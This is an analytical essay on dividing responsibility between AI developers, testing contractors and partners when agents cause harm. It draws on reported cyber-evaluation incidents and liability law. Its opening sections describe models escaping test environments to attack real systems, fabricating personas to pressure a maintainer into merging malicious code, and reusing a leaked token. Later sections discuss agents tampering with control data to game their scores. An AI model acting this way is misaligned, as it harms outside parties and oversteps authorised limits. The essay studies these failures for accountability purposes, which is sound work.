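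AISI ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public and tried to put a server holding attack code on the internet, but the set-up didn't work. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

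The prompt listed the networks agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but it didn't cover what agents could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. However, agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

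Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions that some outside observers thought the models obviously shouldn't have had open internet access, especially after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had disclosed that attack four days before AISI's test began, which supports their criticism. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

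Others said nobody should be surprised when a model told to hack something hacks real systems. That is reasonable for an agent that attacks the wrong machine, but less convincing for one that invents people to deceive a volunteer, which the task did not require.

### Who controlled what

The table covers Anthropic's incidents at Irregular. "At the time" means before Anthropic's search in July.

| Contributing fact | Who controlled it | Who knew at the time |
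|---|---|---|
| Network: the exercise machines could reach the internet | Irregular, which built the environment; Anthropic could have insisted on a check | Neither company |
| Prompt: it ruled out internet access and set no limits on the search | Anthropic | Anthropic knew the wording, but neither company knew the claim about the internet was false |
| Target name: it matched a real website (Opus 4.7's runs only) | Irregular | Neither company |
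| Model behaviour: the models explained away warning signs and pressed on | Anthropic, through training and the choice of model | Anthropic knew of milder cases, but its tests had missed anything this severe |
| Log review: the records showed the intrusions | Both companies | Neither company |

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. In their accounts, neither company explains what it had thought the arrangement was, so it is hard to say which of them should have asked. Irregular now plans to work with its customers to document the set-up and assumptions of every exercise.

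The companies' ignorance doesn't excuse much, because both could easily have found out. Someone could have tested the connection before the first run, and Anthropic concedes that either company could have read the logs more thoroughly. Of the two, only Anthropic had trained the models and studied their earlier misbehaviour.

Control was divided differently at AISI. The institute controlled the network, the prompt and the monitoring, and knew that internet access was on. Anthropic and OpenAI controlled the models' training and had let AISI run them without filters.

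### Two tests of cause

Lawyers usually begin with the "but-for" test, which counts a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The open connection was a cause under this test because no model could have reached an outside company without it.

For the other factors, Anthropic could rerun the accident with one thing changed, which is rarely possible. Here are the main results.

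- **The prompt.** With no reminder of the task's limits, Mythos 5 never stopped in the reruns. When researchers inserted a reminder immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time. If the reminder came three turns earlier, the figure was 40%.
- **Permission.** Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of what remained was reading. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.
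- **A way out.** When researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

So the wording of the prompt probably passes the test too. The experiment with Mythos 5 leaves some doubt about how well a single sentence at the start would have worked, because its run lasted almost 1,900 actions and reminders quickly lost their effect.

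Whether a different model would have prevented these incidents depends on which model is substituted. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it declined to go ahead in about 23% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined every time, so using either of them would probably have stopped the attack there. But at the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead as well, whereas the older Sonnet 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. When judging a developer, the sensible comparison is with a model it could reasonably have supplied instead.

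These replays are imperfect. They put a model in the middle of a record that it or another model had already produced, often for just one turn. In the longer reruns, another AI model simulated the responses from the outside world.

Failure to read the logs was a but-for cause of only some of the incidents. Reading the January log afterwards could not have prevented the January intrusion. But the research model later got out by the same route as the early Opus 4.6, and if either company had read the January log promptly, it could have closed that route months before the research model used it.

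The but-for test goes wrong when a loss has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose models from two developers each break into the same company and copy the same 400 customer records. Without either one of the models, the other would still have copied all 400, so under a literal reading of the test, neither developer caused the loss.

The NESS test avoids this result because a factor has to be necessary to only one sufficient set of conditions to count as a cause. One such set contains the first developer's model, the open connection and the company's weak security. Without the model, that set is no longer sufficient, so the first developer is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second. The example is plausible, given what Irregular says about different models attacking one domain.

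In the Opus 4.7 incident, Irregular contributed the open connection and the matching name to the sufficient set. Anthropic contributed the unrestricted prompt, the missing safeguards and a model that didn't check whether it had permission. Both companies therefore pass both tests. Some factors do fail the tests. The matching name, for example, had nothing to do with Mythos 5's package.

The victim's weak security may also have been a cause. Irregular says the real site lacked several common security practices, and better ones might have kept the models out. But a company with poor passwords hasn't wronged the people who break in, and this one had no reason to expect to be the target of someone else's security test.

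### "Closer to operational"

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the training that is supposed to make a model behave well. The false prompt and the open connection gave this some support. Constantin makes a similar argument about all four developers. One badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier, and would be less alarming evidence about the models than four companies losing control of them independently.

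The label affects who looks responsible. Irregular and whoever at Anthropic should have supervised it look responsible for an operational failure, while Anthropic alone looks responsible for an alignment failure.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the July judgement, saying it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. The evidence on Mythos 5 is particularly strong. Researchers showed each result the model had seen during its run, without context, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, but the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning about 1% of the time during the incident. In another experiment, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model took actions outside the exercise just as often.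 It dropped its original plan only when told outright that the host was on the public internet.

AISI's case supports the change of view. The operators knew that Mythos 5 had internet access, so a false statement that it had none can't explain what it did. AISI is still unsure how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

Anthropic also found that one of its own decisions had probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Staff found the version without this training much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. Irregular had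 no say in that decision and probably no way of knowing about it.

In the reruns, models differed greatly in what they were willing to do. Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model because most leading models would have found the site easy to exploit, but that argument only addresses what models can do.

There are reasons not to blame the models' behaviour alone. Anthropic's researchers used AI graders for much of the analysis, and they regard their evidence about the models' internal states as weak. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments, and it calls the configuration error the "proximate cause". In law, that phrase means a cause close enough to the harm to attract liability. Anthropic has shown only that the connection was necessary, and its own experiments suggest that the model's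 behaviour often was too. The question of which kind of failure the incidents were "closer to" is therefore not very useful. They were workflow-level failures, and each company could have fixed part of the workflow.

METR may offer a helpful independent view. Anthropic has given it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and AISI also intends to work with METR. As of November 23, METR's online publications list included no report on either investigation.

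### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic promised to treat the fixes as its own responsibility and connected this promise to the engineering practice of blameless post-mortems. In these reviews, staff look for the causes of a failure without punishing anyone, so that people will be honest about what went wrong.

This is a good rule for making repairs, because two companies that each wait for the other to act may leave a fault in place for a long time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the promise had some practical effect. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new practices, which include checking before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed and confirming that the task can be solved. It also admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration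 of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts.

However, the statement doesn't accurately describe who was responsible, because Irregular chose the name and built the environment. If its customer accepts all the responsibility, outsiders may learn less about what Irregular should have done, and Irregular has less reason to explain itself. Anthropic also can't fix the whole problem alone, because OpenAI, Meta and Google were using Irregular's exercises too, and Anthropic has no authority over what they agree with Irregular.

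The words "as if" also let Anthropic deny responsibility later. An organisation whose customer data a model has copied may not care much for a blameless process. It will want to know who will answer its questions and pay its costs.

When incidents at several companies share a cause but each company answers only for itself, the public can be slow to learn the full pattern. Irregular says it published its own account after its customers' announcements out of respect for their processes. That is understandable in a supplier, but it meant that nobody outside could see the whole pattern until Google's confirmation in September, seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure.

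### How far contractors resemble customers

A testing contractor is an unusual partner because it works for the developer, which needs the results to decide whether and how to release a model, and because its task is to attack something. These facts and the developer's say over the model, prompt and safeguards give the developer more control over the contractor, and more reason to supervise it, than it would have with a bank that has bought access to a chatbot.

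Anthropic has since checked its claim that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the incidents. In tests on records of the first three incidents, the cybersecurity filters intervened almost immediately, while processing the instructions. A more general filter, which Anthropic's coding product uses to stop dangerous actions, was less reliable. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Ordinary customers therefore have some protection that Irregular lacked, though a harmful run that looks like legitimate work could still get through.

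Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to conduct a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for caution. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs that the model couldn't finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time, while a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, never tried. The jobs were deliberately impossible, so these rates don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use, but customers sometimes set impossible tasks by accident.

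Contractors and customers are otherwise alike. Either may connect a model to the wrong network, describe the environment incorrectly or fail to read the logs, and the developer may not know. AISI is a tester, but it resembles a commercial customer because it designed the task and ran the systems itself. The developers influenced its test mainly through how they had trained their models and the terms on which they allowed the filters to be off. OpenAI is now reviewing how it agrees the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests to enable internet access or reduce safeguards.

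Customers with gated access are the closest match. Some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without cybersecurity safeguards for their own work. Anthropic's new practices for testers don't yet cover these partners, but the company said at the end of August that it was preparing separate practices for them. Until those apply, these partners have the same kind of model that Irregular had, usually with less help from Anthropic in setting up the task.

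## Control, knowledge and benefit as grounds of responsibility

A customer with gated access usually writes its own instructions, connects its own data and decides how to score the agent. If the agent injures someone, the developer can say that it made none of these choices, and the customer can say that it had no part in training the model. The usual test for settling such a dispute is which choices each side controlled and what each could have foreseen.

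### The argument from control and foresight

The argument has three premises:

1. A party answers for a harm to the extent that it controlled a choice that mattered and could foresee the result.
2. The developer controls the model's training, its release and its default safeguards.
3. The partner controls the agent's tools and permissions, the scorer and any human review.

If choices on both sides mattered and both sides could foresee the harm, they share responsibility for it.

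Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, lists control, foreseeability, benefit and capability as four principles for dividing duties between companies. The essay *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the website software Drupal, defends the link between control and responsibility with an example from outside AI. In many US states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar doesn't control the car, but it controls whether to serve another drink and can foresee a crash.

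The first premise is harder to apply to a party that has given up control. The EU AI Act relaxes some duties for developers that release their weights freely, and Teichmann explains that such a developer can no longer direct what others do with the model. That may excuse the developer from supervising later uses, but it is still responsible for the release, which it controlled and knew to be irreversible. Even *Responsibility follows control*, which firmly supports open weights, accepts that the release of a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over it.

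The second premise is true of the training process but less true of its results. Anthropic chose to release a version of Mythos 5 that had not been trained to respect limits, but nobody there chose the attacks that followed.

A coding agent may write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the surrounding system permits it, and the partner usually sets the permissions. However, the developer of a hosted model decides when to update it. Suppose a partner tests its scorer for two months and finds no cheating, and the developer then replaces the model with one that cheats more. The partner's workflow is now less safe even though the partner has changed nothing. How control is divided between developer and partner therefore depends on the arrangement between them.

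### Foreseeing a type of failure

A developer may know that agents cheat without knowing that this agent will discard these control samples. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can explain how the system works.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, replies that a company needs to foresee only the category of harm. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die can't predict the next roll, but it can calculate that five rolls in a row will match about once in 1,300 tries. If matching rolls caused damage, the maker could hardly call it unforeseeable.

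This reply depends on how broadly one describes the category. Nobody could have foreseen that Mythos 5 would go looking for money to pay for a phone number, though anyone can foresee that something may go wrong. A sensible test is whether the party could have worked out from the description what precaution to take. "Agents sometimes tamper with the data behind their own score" passes, because the developer could conclude from it that it should warn its partners, and the drug company that it should put its control readings out of the agent's reach.

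A test based on what a party actually knew would also reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim it didn't know about a problem, while one that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself. The premise should therefore cover what a party would have learned from reasonable checks, as well as what it knew.

### When nobody controls the interaction

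In a workflow-level failure, neither company designed the interaction that causes the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the worry about such cases to Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias argued that if a machine behaves in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control, society must either ban it or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does.

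The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

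That reasoning applies readily to partners, since whoever deploys a workflow has decided to combine its parts. It also applies to a developer that has approved a named company for a stated use, as may happen under gated access. It applies only weakly to a developer whose customer signed up anonymously with a credit card.

Hilbert goes further, arguing that the chain of human choices never breaks, because people set the goals that a model learns to pursue, even when it pursues them by reward hacking. This is largely right about causes, but it doesn't show that any of those choices was careless. Suppose a developer tests its model thoroughly, a partner hardens its scorer, and the agent still finds a harmful route that no reasonable check would have revealed. Both companies controlled choices that mattered, but neither could foresee the result. Under the first premise, nobody is responsible,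 and the injured person bears the loss. This leaves a responsibility gap, although a much narrower one than Matthias described.

### Many hands and separate modules

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the "problem of many hands", which Helen Nissenbaum identified as a barrier to accountability in computing. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to tell who is responsible for it. Suppose four companies each make an oversight, and any one of them could have prevented a laboratory accident by being more careful. Each can truthfully say that any of the other three could have prevented it, but that can't be a valid excuse, because it would excuse all four.

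In practice, it is hard to find out what each company did. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make failures hard to trace and each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds the same dilution of accountability between teams inside a single company, and that people sometimes shift blame to the AI system or its users. The many-hands problem is therefore a good reason to require records rather than to excuse everyone involved.

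Blame can also fall on a "liability sink". Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where this is a human operator with little control over an automated system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a supervisor who approves an agent's last step and is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty memory system behind the error is not. A partner's overworked reviewer could easily be in the same position, with perhaps only 20 seconds to decide whether to press "approve". The control premise protects such people if it counts the control they actually had.

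Dividing a system into modules makes it easier for developers to disown what others do with their models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses David Widder and Dawn Nafus's interviews with engineers, which suggest that people take responsibility for the component they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

The engineers' attitude has some merit. *Responsibility follows control* argues that Drupal isn't responsible for a fraudulent website merely because the site runs on its code. But the project accepts duties over what it controls. When someone privately reports a security flaw, its security team keeps the report confidential while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. A developer that hosts its model can less easily disclaim responsibility for how customers use it than Drupal can, because the developer runs the model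 each time a customer uses it. And a developer that has vetted 200 biology companies can't claim to know as little about them as Drupal knows about its users.

### Benefit and capacity as rival grounds

Another approach is to make those who profit from a deployment pay for the harm it causes. This can cover cases that the control argument leaves out, because it doesn't require anyone to have been careless. If a deployment earns the partner $9 million a year and the developer $1 million, and it causes $50 million in harm, the partner would owe $45 million and the developer $5 million. Hilbert describes a scheme of roughly this kind for vaccines in the United States, where a tax on each dose pays for a compensation fund. About 60% of the fund's awards are settlements, which the government pays without deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury.

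But the shares would be the same if the developer had hidden a known defect, so benefit is a poor guide to fault. It is also little help in judging non-profit users. AISI made no money from the test in which agents attacked real people and organisations, but it still had to answer for how it ran the test. Benefit is better suited to deciding who should pay when nobody was at fault, or when nobody can establish who was.

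Capacity to prevent harm, the other rival ground, differs from control because it covers what a party could do as well as the choices it has already made. A developer may have had no say in a partner's workflow and still be able to block a dangerous action or suspend the partner's account. If it can do so with little effort or expense and knows that people are in danger, it seems to have a duty to act.

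Capacity alone, however, is too broad a ground for responsibility. Better security might have kept Opus 4.7 out of the company it attacked, so on this ground the company would share responsibility for being attacked. The most competent party would also have the most duties, and a developer might build fewer tools for intervening to avoid them. Capacity works better as an addition to control, so that a party that has helped to create a risk should use whatever means it has to reduce it.

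### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) combine these ideas. They distinguish between companies that cause a harm, companies that contribute to one, and companies whose products or services are directly linked to one through a business relationship.

Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017) sets out what a company should do in each category. A company that causes harm should stop it, prevent it from recurring and remedy it. A contributor should do the same in proportion to its contribution, and use its influence over others to reduce any remaining harm. A company that is only linked to the harm has to use its influence, or try to gain some, but need not provide a remedy. Ruggie (2016), who led the UN's work on the principles, adds that such a company must be prepared to end the relationship,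 particularly if the abuse is severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time.

OpenAI caused the harm to Hugging Face because it ran the test itself. Anthropic contributed to the harm at Irregular through its prompt and its model. In the hypothetical case of the hospital that connected an agent to its live appointment records, the developer is only linked to the harm, because an ordinary script would have done the same damage. The developer would owe the 200 patients no remedy, but it should press the hospital to fix its set-up.

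The difficult cases lie between contributing to a harm and being linked to it, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer the second label. In the drug screen, a developer that saw its agents discard controls and said nothing would be a contributor, because the partner needed a warning and didn't get one. If the developer had clearly warned the partner and been ignored, "linked" would be a fairer description.

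The principles can't settle every dispute over AI. They concern human rights, so they fit a leak of patient records or an unsafe drug trial better than a company's wasted research budget. They are also voluntary, and applying the phrase "to the extent of their contribution" still requires someone to determine how much each party contributed.

### Who can prevent the harm more cheaply?

Economists instead ask which rule would prevent the most harm for the least money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's work on accident law to argue that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, a party that faces no liability will tend to do too little.

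Suppose a developer has 200 partners, and each faces a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs outsiders $50 million. The expected harm is $500,000 a year per partner, or $100 million in all. For $20 million a year, the developer can change the model in a way that halves every partner's risk. The change is worthwhile because it prevents $50 million in expected harm each year.

Each partner can also add a workflow check that removes 80% of its own risk. The value of the developer's fix then depends on how many partners have added one.

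| Partners using the check | Expected harm without the fix | Harm the fix prevents | Gain after paying for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| Half | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| All | $20 million | $10 million | −$10 million |

The fix is no longer worthwhile once more than three-quarters of the partners use the check. A developer could therefore argue that it should leave the problem to the partners.

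But the partners' checks also cost money. If each check costs $100,000, all 200 cost $20 million and leave $20 million of expected harm, for a total of $40 million. The developer's fix alone costs $20 million and leaves $50 million of expected harm, for a total of $70 million, so the checks are better. If each check costs $300,000, the total with checks rises to $80 million and the fix is better. The totals are equal when each check costs $250,000.

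A partner that had to pay for all the harm would still buy the check at $300,000 if the developer did nothing, because the check would save it $400,000 in expected damages. A rule that put the whole burden on partners would then lead to 200 purchases, each sensible for the partner, but a worse result than a single fix by the developer.

Partners may also buy too few checks. A partner that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage would spend no more than $40,000 on a check that prevents $400,000 of harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that careful checking produces tools and safety knowledge that help everyone, while the company doing it bears the full cost. Similarly, the developer will pay for its $20 million fix only if it expects to bear at least 40% of the $50 million that the fix would save.

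These calculations assume that the fix and the check work independently. If they catch the same failures, the fix may add nothing once every partner has the check. If the fix catches exactly the failures the check misses, it saves $20 million and breaks even. A one-off fix that lasted several years would look better than one with a yearly cost.

The size of the worst case matters even more. Suppose each biology partner had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $50 billion outbreak. The expected harm across 200 partners would be $1 billion a year, and even if all of them used the check, the developer's fix would still save $100 million a year. Nobody knows such probabilities precisely, so a developer would be unwise to skip a cheap fix just because partners are supposed to have their own protection.

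### What happens if only the partner has a duty

The table treats the partners' checks as given, but a developer can change its behaviour when it knows that the law will make partners act. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this formally. Laufer compares it to food safety in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If restaurants have to inspect every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers may relax their own quality controls.

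In the simplest version of the model, the developer first raises a product's safety from zero to some level *d*, and a partner then adds *p*. Final safety is *d* + *p*, and revenue rises in proportion to it. The companies share the revenue, and each pays for its own safety work at a cost that rises with the square of the amount. With an equal split and the simplest numbers, their profits are:

- developer: ½(*d* + *p*) − *d*²
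- partner: ½(*d* + *p*) − *p*²

Each company tries to maximise its own profit, and if either walks away, both earn nothing. Without regulation, each stops adding safety at 0.25, where a little more would cost as much as it earned, so final safety is 0.50.

Now suppose the law requires the partner's finished product to reach 0.49, which is less safe than the product already is. The developer now knows that the partner must reach 0.49 whatever the developer does. If the developer does nothing, the partner will still make a tiny profit by doing all the safety work itself, so it will stay in business. The developer then keeps half the revenue and has no safety costs.

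| Rule | Developer's work | Partner's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Partner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Partner's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, finished product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and the lowest of them cut it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share. A minimum above the unregulated level can't backfire, but it can still shift safety work from the developer to the partner. If the partner's product has to reach 0.6, it becomes safer, but the developer contributes only about 0.05.

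The last row of the table shows why both companies might welcome regulation. Each would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to do it, and a rule that binds both removes the problem. In a fuller form of the model, the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues prove in a revised version of the paper that weak minimums can backfire there too, as long as the companies would invest in both without regulation. They also find that safety never falls below the unregulated level if the regulator sets a minimum for the developer alone.

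The model assumes that the partner's safety work can fully replace the developer's. This fits some workflow-level failures, which either side could have prevented, but a partner can't easily fix a dangerous tendency it doesn't know the AI has. The model also rewards safety through revenue, although harm to outsiders often costs neither company a sale. Laufer says the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

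Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer with several competing customers and found that a minimum standard for the customers' products never reduced the developer's safety work and sometimes increased it. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model's result to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate fees after the developer has done its safety work, so a developer that does less cannot charge as much.

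The risk that developers will withdraw effort therefore depends partly on how partners pay them. But Tsoy finds that a developer may also do too little safety work when unregulated, because that work benefits every customer and the fees don't fully cover its cost. His model covers everyday errors such as bad advice and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it offers little reassurance about a biology partner whose worst failure could be an outbreak.

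## Liability under tort and product law

Courts decide injury claims under existing law, regardless of what economists would recommend. Suppose the company in the drug screen example scores its agent on how many compounds it clears as harmless. The agent discards control samples with ordinary readings, which makes chance variation look larger than it is, so fewer compounds stand out as toxic. One wrongly cleared compound reaches a clinical trial and damages a volunteer's liver.

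The volunteer signed a consent form at the clinic, but she has no agreement with the developer or the drug company. She would normally sue the drug company first. If it is bankrupt, or its insurer refuses to pay, her lawyers will consider suing the developer.

### Negligence

Courts usually recognise a duty not to cause foreseeable physical injury, even to strangers. In Hilbert's view, foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, even if the developer argues that nobody could have predicted this particular tampering. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites decisions from Australia, Britain and Canada that support this view. Researchers have published so much about reward hacking that a developer would struggle to deny that it could foresee an agent corrupting its own data.

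A hacked company would have more trouble recovering damages in negligence than the volunteer would. Its losses may be mostly staff time and repair bills, and US courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

The volunteer must next show that the developer fell short of reasonable care. The developer might answer that it tested its model as thoroughly as its rivals did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case that weakens this defence. A tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was common at the time, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk, can serve as evidence of what reasonable practice is.

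The same comparison of costs applies to a failure to warn. Suppose the developer knew about the tampering and could have warned all its partners for $100,000. If the warning would have prevented one $5 million injury every ten years, it was worth $500,000 a year, so failing to give it looks careless.

Causation may be harder to prove. If the drug company kept the raw readings, an expert can rerun the analysis with every control included and see whether the screen would have caught this compound. If the readings are gone, the volunteer has to argue from error rates. Suppose a screen without tampering would have wrongly cleared 5 toxic compounds, and the agent's screen cleared those 5 and 20 more. The chance that her compound was cleared because of the tampering is 20 in 25, or 80%, above the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If a screen without tampering would have missed 15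 of the 25, the chance falls to 40% and she would probably lose. Courts can be wary of relying on statistics alone.

She must also show that the developer's wrongdoing caused her injury. If she claims the developer gave no warning, she must show that the drug company would have acted on one. The developer could also argue that the company broke the chain of causation by leaving the controls editable. That argument tends to fail when the other party's carelessness was foreseeable. Even AISI's specialists have misconfigured a test, which suggests that the company's mistake could have been foreseen.

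### Product defects

A product claim concerns the condition of the product as well as the conduct of its maker. The American Law Institute publishes influential summaries of US case law called Restatements, and its product liability volume distinguishes three kinds of defect. State laws vary, and courts don't have to follow the Restatements.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, as when a corrupted copy of a model skips its safety filter. Liability is strict, so the developer pays even if it took every possible care. Reward hacking doesn't fit this category well, because every correct copy of the model has the same tendency.

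A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it makes the product unreasonably unsafe. Anthropic has two versions of Mythos 5, for example, and a claimant could argue that the one trained to respect limits was a reasonable alternative design. Anthropic could respond that this version was less usable and might not have prevented the injury.

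A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning or instruction. In practice, American courts judge design and warning claims much like negligence claims, by asking what was reasonable.

The volunteer must first establish that the model is a product. US law is unsettled on this, since product rules developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a final ruling.

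### When the model reaches the victim through a partner

American courts developed the following rules for suppliers of physical goods, such as valves, chemicals and cars, that reach users through another party. The rules apply to a hosted model only by analogy, which a court might reject.

**Component suppliers.** A company that supplies a sound component is generally not liable just because someone else built it into a dangerous product. A valve maker, for example, can't be expected to inspect every machine that contains one of its valves. The supplier is liable if a defect in the component itself causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component, the integration makes the finished product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

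In the drug screen, the developer would argue that it supplied a general-purpose model and that the drug company designed the scorer. This is a good defense if the developer provided only access and technical documents, because ordinary technical advice about a component doesn't count as substantial participation. The defense could fail if the developer's engineers wrote the scorer or decided that the agent should be able to edit the controls.

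The exception can discourage developers from helping partners design safer workflows, because a developer that helps takes on more legal risk than one that stays away, even though its help may prevent injuries. A court can reduce this problem by treating a known tendency to tamper as a defect in the model itself, so that staying away gives the developer less protection.

**Expert intermediaries.** A drug maker can usually warn the doctor and rely on the doctor to inform the patient. Courts apply a similar rule to suppliers of industrial materials. In California, the supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a buyer that already knows the danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to protect people who later encounter the material.

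The developer would argue in its defence that a drug company knows far more about toxicity than an AI developer does. But the relevant danger is an agent that manipulates its own data, and a company full of toxicologists may know nothing about that. The defence is much stronger if the company has its own AI specialists and tested the agent for cheating before using it, and weaker if the developer learns that the company ignores warnings. Passing a warning on to the volunteer would do little good because she can't inspect the controls, so the company has to act on it.

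Under **negligent entrustment**, a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use something in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. For example, someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk can be liable for the crash.

The developer of the screening model would argue that a licensed drug company is a suitable user. That argument is weaker if the developer's vetting revealed that the company had twice used unchecked AI results in safety decisions and had no one qualified to supervise the agent. Vetting therefore carries some legal risk, because a claimant can later use what the developer learned. Vetting badly doesn't remove the risk, because "reason to know" also covers warning signs in information the developer already had.

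**Warnings after sale.** Many US states recognise a duty to warn about dangers that a seller discovers after supplying a product. Under the Restatement, a seller should warn if four conditions hold:

- it knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the users, who are probably unaware of the risk;
- it can reach them in a way that lets them act;
- the risk is serious enough to justify the cost of the warning.

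Suppose the developer's own tests reveal the tampering two months after the drug company begins its screen. With gated access, the developer has the company's contact details and can email it that afternoon. All four conditions hold if the trial hasn't started. If the volunteer has already taken the drug, a warning comes too late to prevent her injury, though it may still protect others. The result would also differ for open weights, because the developer may have no idea who downloaded them, though it could still publish a notice.

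Under these rules, the developer is reasonably well protected when it supplies a sound model to a capable partner and keeps that partner informed. It is most exposed to liability when it knows something the partner doesn't, or helps build the part that fails.

### The EU's revised product law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. Software now counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, which settles a question that American courts struggle with. A company that develops software, including an AI system, counts as its manufacturer. A model that a partner connects to its own product can be a component. In-house tools aren't automatically exempt, since the definition of "manufacturer" includes companies that develop a product for their own use.

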